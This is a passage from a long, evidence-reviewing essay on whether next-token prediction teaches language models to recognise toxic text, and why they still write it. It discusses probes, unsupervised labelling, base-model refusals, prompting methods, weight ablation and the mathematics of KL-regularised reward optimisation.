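$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the comparison between two responses to the same prompt. By this measure, the better response is the one to which the model assigns a higher probability.

That is a serious problem for toxicity. Suppose that, in the middle of a flame war, a model gives a certain insult a probability of 0.20 and a certain apology 0.01. The insult's reward is then higher than the apology's by $\alpha \ln 20$, or about $3\alpha$. The mathematics is fine, but it assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal at earning the true reward, which for a flame war means assuming that the participants were writing well.

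The assumption is more sensible for selected data. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier extracted rewards from fine-tuning sets for tasks such as summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. Someone had chosen those examples because they were worth imitating, whereas most text on the web was not selected that way.

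Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that the endogenous reward's preferences are close to the true ones if the model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's. The theorem has the same limitation, because if the "experts" are 4chan posters, it guarantees only that the reward closely matches what 4chan posters tend to write.

In a more promising version, the model gets a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". The researchers treat this as a special case of their formula. It is almost the same as self-diagnosis, and the standard comes from outside the model, through the question. One of their experiments shows how much the instruction matters. With an instruction written for academic users, the reward picked the preferred response 77% of the time on academic data and 53% on entertainment data. With an instruction written for entertainment,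 the figures were 30% and 72%.

On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the endogenous reward averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the comparison. On the safety questions it scored 91.2%, against 95.7% for that model. But the researchers read this reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Its preference for safe responses could come from that training, so the result doesn't show whether prediction alone produces it. The researchers acknowledge that the method could reward socially harmful output if the model had learned harmful biases.

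Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give another reason to distrust rewards based on a model's own probabilities. They compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. An *explicit* reward model computes its score from the activations for the whole response, while an *implicit* one computes it from how much training has changed the response's log-probability.

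In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. The researchers then paraphrased the responses, keeping their meaning. The explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

The reason is that probabilities at each position must add up to one, so training that makes one word more likely takes probability from other words, including those with the same meaning. Rewarding "yes" can therefore lower the reward for "certainly".

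In a more realistic test with chat responses, explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated text (66.5% against 60.2%). But when the researchers moved both kinds of model from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did better (72.0% against 62.1%). So implicit rewards are especially sensitive to wording, but they aren't worse at everything.

This is only indirect evidence against the endogenous reward, because Razin and colleagues trained their implicit models on preference pairs, while the endogenous reward comes from a model without further training. The dependence on exact words is still a concern, since rephrasing a sentence also changes its raw log-probability. But the success of the explicit models supports the prediction view, because they generalised to paraphrases using activations that were already similar for similar meanings. The activations seem to be a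 much better place to look for a judgment than the probability of the text.

### Finding the labels without people

The best reply to the sceptic on labels is a method that gets the labels from the model itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a base model and unlabelled examples, then searches for the set of labels that is most coherent as a whole, as scored by the model.

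It scores a labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. It is high when all the labels seem to follow one rule. The term $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as one label that ranks A above B and another that ranks B above A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

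The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label most likely under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. It can correct early mistakes later. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

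The task closest to toxicity was to choose the "more helpful and harmless" of two responses from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the majority vote of four people counted as the correct answer. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual human annotators. Asking the base model directly often did no better than guessing, so the search had found something that a simple prompt missed.

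Wen and colleagues were suspicious of this result, so they repeated the experiments with the labels removed from the file, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code and a different model. They couldn't rule out that Llama's pretraining data included some of the benchmark answers. However, they also used ICM to label private data with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and an assistant trained with the resulting reward model scored higher on safety than one trained with human labels.

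People still contributed the rule against contradictions and the sentence describing the task. Without the rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which is very predictable but useless. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likewise calls the search unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

ICM can also find only concepts that are already natural to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the reader's preference could not be inferred from the question. ICM would have the same difficulty with a forum whose moderators have an unusual idea of rudeness.

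In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested whether toxicity is natural enough, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They took comments from Civil Comments and wrote statements claiming that each comment had a certain property, such as toxicity or sexual explicitness. They then used several methods to identify which statements were true, while a second property was also present in the data as a distraction.

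Most methods found the property that was most prominent in the model, regardless of which property the prompt specified. On these comments, that property was toxicity, so the methods did well when the prompt was about toxicity and badly when it was about something else and toxicity was the distraction.

Both sides can cite this result. It is some of the best evidence that a base model distinguishes toxic text without any labels, since the method found toxicity when the researchers were looking for another property. But it also shows that the method doesn't reliably find the property someone is looking for. If politics had stood out more than toxicity, as it might on a political forum, someone using the same method to detect toxicity could have ended up sorting comments by party.

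Some of the unsupervised methods also lack one bit of information. They find a direction along which statements differ but don't identify which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues picked the end that agreed better with the correct answers. Without that bit, a moderator might delete the civil comments instead of the toxic ones.

The conditions in these tests are also easier than those in the real world. Canavan and colleagues varied the proportions of the two classes in tests on mathematics solutions and malicious computer commands, and found that no method was reliably good. Toxic comments are usually rare, so class proportions matter for toxicity detection too.

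I would therefore weaken the sceptic's first claim a good deal.

A predictor does not need thousands of labels for a concept as familiar as toxicity, but someone still has to name the concept and check that the answer is about it.

### Trigger words and formats

Even with good labels, a probe may learn the wrong distinction. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) studies probes for detecting malicious requests. Their failures are useful, though indirect, evidence about toxicity.

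The researchers trained each probe on one collection of harmless requests and one of malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections. The researchers then tested them on malicious requests from other collections. The results below are for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Every item in it is malicious, so accuracy is the share the probe classified as malicious.

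| Model | Version | Familiar collections | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | Base | 99.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4b | Tuned | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 99.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 99.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tuned | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The base models did about as badly as the tuned ones, so assistant training is neither the cause nor the cure.

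Three further tests suggest that the probes had learned to recognize wording and form rather than harm. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar collections, so a probe could do well there without detecting harm. The researchers also had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these as malicious. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest.

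When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes depended on the format of the instructions. This is plausible, but the probes also tended to classify unfamiliar malicious requests as harmless. A probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would also do well on the rephrased requests, even if it didn't depend on format.

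The training data is probably a large part of the problem. If all the harmless examples come from one collection and all the malicious ones from another, a probe can succeed by recognising which collection an example came from. A probe's failure there doesn't show that the model lacks better information. ToxiGen avoids the worst of this problem because GPT-3 generated both its toxic and its benign statements.

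*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) gives a partial answer. Using 13 benchmarks, David and Fomin trained each probe on several collections at once and tested it only on a collection left out of its training. They also added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction.

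The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, where the probes were already doing well. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked nearly as well, with a gain of 3.6 points on Llama. The request to classify seems to have mattered more than the category names, though the names did help at very low false-alarm rates.

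The results for probes without any instruction may matter more to the sceptic. David and Fomin tested how well a malicious direction carried over to a new source and got an AUC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen. On Gemma it was 0.74, and the instruction raised it to 0.93. These figures are far better than the collapse above would suggest. AUC ignores where the cut-off lies, so a probe can rank new requests well even if its cut-off is badly placed. Training on varied sources probably helped too.

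But David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Their instruction also follows a user's message in a chat, so the experiment provides little evidence about base models. Probes still fail under other conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training on long inputs to fix this cost over ten times as much.

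For toxicity, the sceptic's second claim is therefore a good reason to distrust a probe's high score on familiar data, but a weaker reason to think the model has learned only words and formats. A convincing test would compare toxic and civil comments that use the same vocabulary and come from the same forum, then repeat the comparison on a different forum.

### Evidence from chat models

Wang, Wei and colleagues also asked their models directly whether requests were safe, and the answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time on the same collections where probes had failed. These answers can't show what the models learned about harm from prediction alone, because the researchers asked only tuned models, which people had already trained to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

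*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents MULI, a detector with the same limitation. MULI uses the probabilities that a chat model assigns to the first word of its reply. A model that is about to refuse gives more probability to words such as "Sorry", so a simple classifier can flag toxic prompts with little extra computation, before the model writes anything. But chat models learn to refuse when they are trained as assistants, and a base model is unlikely to answer an insult with an apology. To test prediction alone, one would have to run the same detector on the base model and compare its accuracy.

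### Whose judgment is correct?

The sceptic's third claim is that the labels, treated so far as the correct answers, often aren't correct, because people disagree about toxicity for reasons that more careful labelling won't remove.

Dialect is one reason for this view. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect, so some of the original labels evidently reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

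Toxicity labels also depend on the annotators' own views. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Changing the annotators can therefore raise the toxicity ratings of one of these kinds of text while lowering those of the other.

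Context had a smaller effect in the one setting that Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues tested for *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020). They showed some annotators a Wikipedia comment alone and others the same comment with the previous post and the discussion title. In one experiment, about 5% of comments got the opposite label when annotators saw the context. That is a small share, but on many sites an even smaller share of comments is toxic. One previous post is also very little context compared with knowing the people involved.

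Disagreement among readers limits how well any classifier can do. If 7 out of 10 readers find a comment toxic, a classifier that calls it toxic will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no classifier can do better. Labeling by majority vote hides this limit. The comment is labeled "toxic", and a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 looks underconfident, even though 0.7 describes the readers more accurately.

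Separating toxic from non-toxic text correctly could mean agreeing with the majority of some group of annotators, agreeing with the people a comment is about, or applying a written definition such as Perspective's. These standards can give different answers for the same comment. A probe fitted to one group's labels learns that group's standard, including its mistakes about dialect.

The sceptic tends to overlook that the web contains people's reactions to comments as well as the comments, and that these reactions differ between communities. Learning who would be offended by what would help a model predict those reactions. In principle, the model could then judge separately for each group of readers whether they would find a comment toxic, which is more useful than a single verdict. None of the experiments above tests whether base models can do this reliably.

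Even a model that perfectly predicted each group's answer couldn't determine which one a moderator should use. That choice has to come from outside the predictor, but the same is true of toxicity classifiers and reward models, where whoever hires the annotators usually makes it.

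## Why a model that recognises toxic text still writes it

Even if everyone agreed on which comments were toxic and a base model could sort them perfectly, it would still write toxic comments, because its prediction loss is lowest when it produces abuse as often as the people who wrote its training text did.

### Matching the training text

Take a single context, such as the start of a reply in a forum thread. Let $q(x)$ be the share of real texts in which the continuation $x$ follows that context, and let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context is

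$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can't change it. The second is the KL divergence between the real text and the model. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares.

Suppose that 2% of the continuations are abusive, and consider only whether a continuation is abusive. A model that gives abuse a probability of 2% has an average loss of 0.098 nats. The loss rises to 0.139 if the model gives abuse a probability of 0.1%, and to 0.149 if it gives 10%. A model that ruled out abuse completely would have an infinite loss. The best predictor therefore writes abuse 2% of the time, and if it writes 25 continuations, there is a 40% chance that at least one is abusive.

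The same reasoning applies to each context separately. If 30% of replies to a slur are abusive, the best predictor gives abuse a 30% probability there. It has to recognise hostility to raise that probability from 2% to 30% in the right places, but this doesn't make abuse any rarer overall. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) makes the same point about GPT-2, which was trained on a collection where 4.3% of documents scored as toxic. A model trained on such a collection will learn some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective".

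This argument applies to a perfect predictor that picks words at random according to its probabilities. Real models are imperfect, and developers often change how these models pick words. A model that always picks the most likely word would never write the 2% continuation, but it would always write an insult where one was the most likely word.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher models, offers a rough test of this argument. Without a prompt, models of every size wrote text that was moderately less toxic than their training data, so the match wasn't exact, but there was no sign that they amplified the data's toxicity. With a prompt, they wrote more toxic text after more toxic openings, and the increase was steeper in the larger models. This steeper increase is expected, since a better predictor follows its context more closely.

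### Toxicity with and without a prompt

Gehman and colleagues tested five models on RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. Before using the dataset's sentence openings, they had each model write 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens with no prompt except the marker that starts a text. All five models could be expected to produce a passage scoring above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 passages, and most could be expected to produce one above 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, reached high scores soonest, and Gehman and colleagues found a correspondingly high level of toxicity in those books.

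They then had the models write 25 endings for each opening. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic ending. CTRL is a model that takes a tag naming the kind of text to write.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web tag | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia tag | 82% | 44% |

These figures are higher than the rate for a single ending because they count a prompt if any of its 25 endings was toxic. If the endings are independent, GPT-2's 48% implies that on average at least 2.6% of its endings to non-toxic prompts were toxic. For toxic prompts, the 88% implies at least 8.1%.

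GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of the GPT-2 model in this test, yet the two had almost the same results, as one would expect if toxicity comes mainly from the data, because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. The Wikipedia tag made CTRL much less toxic when it generated text without a prompt, but a toxic prompt mostly cancelled the benefit.

Some harmless prompts also led models to write toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to write something with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". A predictor assigns some probability to everything that might follow those words, and on the web some of it is obscene.

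The models wrote more toxic endings after toxic openings, whereas in the original human-written sentences the toxicity of the two halves was slightly negatively correlated (−0.08). This difference may only reflect how the sentences were selected, rather than a failure of the models to match the data. The same may be true of the near-zero correlation that Waldis and colleagues found.

### The same data improves detection and increases abuse

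If recognising abuse and writing it both come from predicting abusive text, training on more of it should increase both. Zhang, Roller and colleagues noticed this pattern in *OPT* (2022), which describes OPT-175B, a model Meta built to be comparable to GPT-3 and trained partly on Reddit discussions. They asked both models whether statements were racist or sexist. OPT-175B's F1 score was 0.667 against GPT-3's 0.628 with no worked examples, and 0.713 against 0.616 with one. OPT-175B was also more likely than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM to continue RealToxicityPrompts with toxic text. Zhang, Roller and colleagues suspected that training on unmoderated social media had made the model both better at detecting toxic text and more likely to write it.

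This was only a suspicion, since the models differed in other ways, and OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 that outsiders could use. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a more controlled comparison, in which the same kind of model was trained on data with and without a toxicity filter. Filtering made the model worse at identifying toxic text and less likely to write it. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that adding 4chan posts had the opposite effects.

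But a model that gets worse at identifying toxic text doesn't always write less of it. Filtering out low-quality pages instead of toxic ones made the model worse at identifying toxicity and also made it write more toxic text.

### Measurements of newer models

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested more recent open models on prompts from DecodingTrust, a collection that includes openings chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. For two of the models, it tested both the base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

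| Model | Version | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 98.4% | 20.9% |

The researchers describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right. They report an expected maximum score of 0.84 for the base Llama model, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. The percentages are more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic ending.

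The difference between GPT-2's 48% and the 20% here also doesn't show that base models have improved, because the prompts differ and Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since 2020. Comparisons within the table are safer. Three base models from three companies had nearly the same results, while tuning made a large difference.

Tuned models still write toxic text when the prompt pushes them toward it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with ToxiGen prompts, and between 34% and 40% of their responses were toxic.

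### Base models that refuse

The best evidence against this account is that base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. Refusal concerns harmful content rather than toxic language, but a model that refuses is acting on a distinction, and the matching argument seems to imply that models don't learn to do that from prediction.

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted each instruction as a user's message and left the assistant's reply blank for the model to fill in. The models generated the most likely word at each step, and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

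On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. Even before any tuning as assistants, these base models treated the two kinds of request differently rather than refusing everything.

Commenters on the post objected that these might not be pure base models. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their web data may contain ChatGPT's refusals. Developers also deliberately add text written by models. Qwen2's pretraining data included text from Qwen 1.5 models, along with instruction data, and one commenter suspected that Qwen 1.5's data was similar. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) went further and rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses.

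Filtering the training text can have a similar effect without adding any refusals. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests in the training text, people fulfil 80 and refuse 20. If a filter deletes 60 of the 80 fulfilled requests because they are unsafe, 20 fulfilled and 20 refused requests remain. The best predictor would then refuse half of such requests instead of a fifth. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text.

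The reply to this objection relies on two older models. The web text used for LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues later checked Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, and found that it refused 13%. They also credit Qi and colleagues with earlier finding refusals in the base version of Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022.

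So chatbot transcripts aren't necessary for refusals, but the older models' refusals are less impressive than you would expect from the numbers. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes it just repeated the instruction. When the researchers steered it toward refusing, it often gave what they call an "incompetent refusal", claiming it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it.

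*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) shows that a high refusal rate can be misleading. Before the researchers tuned it, their model refused every harmful request in Hausa. But an AI judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. It evidently had trouble writing Hausa.

Newer base models refuse harmful requests at very different rates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, report rates of 48.0% for Llama-3-8B, 35.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.6% for Mistral-7B. As far as is publicly known, all three had only predictive training, so the threefold difference probably has a lot to do with their training data. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found refusals in Qwen's pretrained models and took them as a sign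 of at least partial safety training.

The contamination objection therefore seems right about fluent, chatbot-like refusals but too strong about refusals in general. Ordinary text includes examples of people declining to help with crimes, and a predictor can learn from those.

Refusals are also compatible with the matching argument. The researchers labelled the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in the training text may well refuse harmful requests more often than other speakers. One commenter said that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" is much less scrupulous. So the same kind of model can refuse in one setting and be abusive in another. Llama-3-8B refused nearly half of the harmful requests in Yu and colleagues' test, while its close relative Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic endings to almost all the toxic openings from DecodingTrust.

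### Bringing out safer writing with a prompt

If a base model's behaviour depends so much on context, a better context should make it write more safely without any change to its weights. Schick and colleagues, who had asked GPT-2 to diagnose toxic sentences, used the same knowledge to control what it wrote. They call the method self-debiasing, and it works as follows:

1. The model computes the probability of each possible next word $w$ after the text $x$, as usual.
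2. It computes the probabilities again with a sentence placed before $x$, announcing that the following text contains, for example, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language".
3. The algorithm subtracts the second probability from the first to get a difference $\Delta(w)$. This is negative for words that the announcement made more likely.
4. It multiplies the original probability of each such word by $e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and leaves the other words alone. It then rescales everything to add up to one.

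Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.10 after "you are a complete", and the announcement raises this to 0.16. The difference is −0.06. If the announcement makes no other word more likely, the final probability of "idiot" is about 0.057 with $\lambda = 10$ and about 0.006 with $\lambda = 50$.

The researchers tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the 1,225 prompts that had led all of Gehman and colleagues' models to write toxic text. Without self-debiasing, 61.1% of its endings were toxic according to Perspective. With self-debiasing at $\lambda = 100$, 29.5% were. Human raters found a similar proportional drop in endings for 100 of the prompts, from 39.0% to 19.7%, with no loss of fluency. Self-debiasing also made the model somewhat worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 17.5 to 21.4.

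Schick and colleagues avoided asking the model to write text that isn't toxic, though that might seem simpler, partly because models of that time handled negation badly. Another reason is that people seldom announce that a text is not racist unless it might look racist, so a good predictor could follow such an announcement with something close to racism.

Self-debiasing can fail when a text is already very hostile. In one example, a police report quoted a man swearing at a mother and starting a threat, and GPT-2 continued with the same death threat with or without the method. This is probably because announcing abusive language adds little when the text is already abusive, so the difference $\Delta$ is close to zero.

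*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a simpler method called URIAL, which places a short description of a helpful and harmless assistant, and a few sample answers, before the user's question. The usual version has three samples and is 1,011 tokens long. In one sample, someone asks how best to torture a friend who stole their money. The answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive.

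ChatGPT then rated the safety of the models' answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 with no samples, 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight, almost matching the 5.00 of the chat version trained with RLHF. Ordinary question-and-answer samples, without the special style or the description, raised the score only to 1.97. For the larger Llama-2-70b, a single sample about renewable energy raised the score from 1.50 to 4.88. That sample has nothing to do with safety, so most of the improvement must have come from the description and from what the model had already learned about how a polite assistant behaves.

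These results are good evidence that a model learns from prediction how to write safe text as well as abuse. They also show that prediction doesn't make safe text the default. The model has to be prompted to write safely, and another user can prompt it differently. Self-debiasing relies on this in its second step, which uses a prompt that makes abuse more likely. Without the subtraction, that prompt would make the model's output more toxic.

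When Kissane and colleagues added just one sentence describing a polite assistant to Pythia's prompt, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 13% to 100%. Many of these were incompetent refusals, so they warn against relying heavily on the exact rates. Nobody had written the harmful requests in the URIAL test to defeat that particular prompt, so the high scores don't show how well the polite assistant would hold up against a determined attempt to change its character.

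### Are detection and generation separate inside the model?

If a model uses different parts to detect toxic text and to write it, a developer might be able to disable only the parts that write it. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attempts failed because they disabled the wrong parts. One such method finds neurons that respond to toxic text and sets them to zero. On LLaMA-2 this eliminated toxic output, but perplexity rose from 6 to more than 43,000, which means the model was writing gibberish.

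Their own method, EigenShift, changes only the last layer, where a matrix $W$ turns the model's final activations $h$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this calculation into separate directions:

$$Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot h)\, u_i.$$

Here $v_i \cdot h$ measures how active direction $i$ is, $u_i$ represents the words it makes more likely, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The researchers found the directions that were most active just before toxic words, compared with non-toxic ones, and reduced their strength. LLaMA-2's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, but its perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8. The method worked better on MPT, where toxicity fell from 11.1% to 2.3% with almost no increase in perplexity. On GPT-2 XL, toxicity barely fell.

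Shaik and colleagues conclude that detection and generation occupy different subspaces of the last layer. Their evidence is fairly weak because their method does not change the earlier layers. A probe on those layers would work as well as before on any given text, whether or not the conclusion is true. Answering "Is this toxic?" also requires the last layer, so that ability needs a separate test.

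Orgad and colleagues tested such abilities directly, though for harmful content, which in their study includes hate speech. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful responses, then set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The tuned models then gave far fewer harmful responses, even when the researchers started the answer for them, but could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger. Removing the weights that mattered for refusing left the ability to write harmful responses intact.

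*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) similarly finds that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful, while a small set of neurons in the final layer controls whether the model answers or refuses.

This separation appears mainly after safety training. In pretrained Llama models, Orgad and colleagues couldn't reduce harmful responses much without also damaging general ability. They followed OLMo-3-7B through its training and found that, after pretraining and even after SFT, most of the apparent separation disappeared once they disabled refusal. It became more robust only from the DPO stage onward. This is roughly what we would expect from the matching argument, because next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for using different mechanisms to write abuse or dangerous instructions than it uses for other text.

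## The view that safer outputs need a reward

The best possible next-token predictor writes abuse about as often as it appears in the training text. Korbak (2024) concludes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the prediction loss is the wrong objective unless the training data contains only text that people would want the model to write. Advocates of reward optimisation therefore change the objective to favour text that scores well with a toxicity classifier or a reward model.

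### The objective and its optimum

When the only goal is to maximise average reward, the best model writes the highest-scoring text every time, even if that text scores only slightly higher than all the others. A chatbot that gives the same polite reply to every prompt is never toxic, but it's useless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this failure distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

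The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Let $p_0$ be the starting model, $p$ the model in training and $r(x)$ the reward for a text $x$. Training then maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets a given divergence.

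The best $p$ has a simple form. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. The ideal tuned model multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The best predictor matches its training text for nearly the same reason, but here the reward changes the distribution the model should match.

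### How much toxicity is left

Suppose 10% of a base model's outputs are toxic, and a reward model gives every civil output a reward of 3 and every toxic one a reward of 0. A gap of 3 is realistic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so a gap of 3 means a 95% chance that the person prefers the civil one.

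The odds of a toxic output start at 0.1 to 0.9, and the optimum divides them by $e^{3/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds divided by | Toxic share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | about 163,000 | 0.00007% |

The share of toxic responses never reaches zero, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive number stays positive. At $\beta = 1$, eliminating the last 0.55% would raise the expected reward by about 0.017 but add about 0.022 to the penalty, so the optimum still includes it. At $\beta = 0.5$, about 275 in every million responses would still be toxic.

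The reward also leaves the prompt's influence intact. Suppose a hostile prompt makes 90% of the base model's continuations toxic. The same reward at $\beta = 1$ again divides the odds of a toxic continuation by 20, which lowers the toxic share to 31%.

A smaller $\beta$ would fix this, but it also magnifies every other difference in the reward. If two civil replies score 3.0 and 3.5, the optimal policy makes the second more likely by an extra factor of 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. The model then drifts toward whatever else the scorer rewards, and eventually toward collapse.

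Someone who wants a probability of exactly zero can use a hard ban instead. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives every forbidden text zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Rejection sampling, which discards an unacceptable output and generates another, reaches this target without any training. But the ban relies on a classifier to identify forbidden texts, and any toxic text it misses becomes slightly more likely when the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one.

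### The reward as evidence

The formula for $p^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues argue that reward training should be understood as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, a distribution over everything someone might write. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. In the example, the reward counts as evidence of about 20 to 1 in favour of civil text. Halving $\beta$ counts the same evidence twice, which gives 403 to 1.

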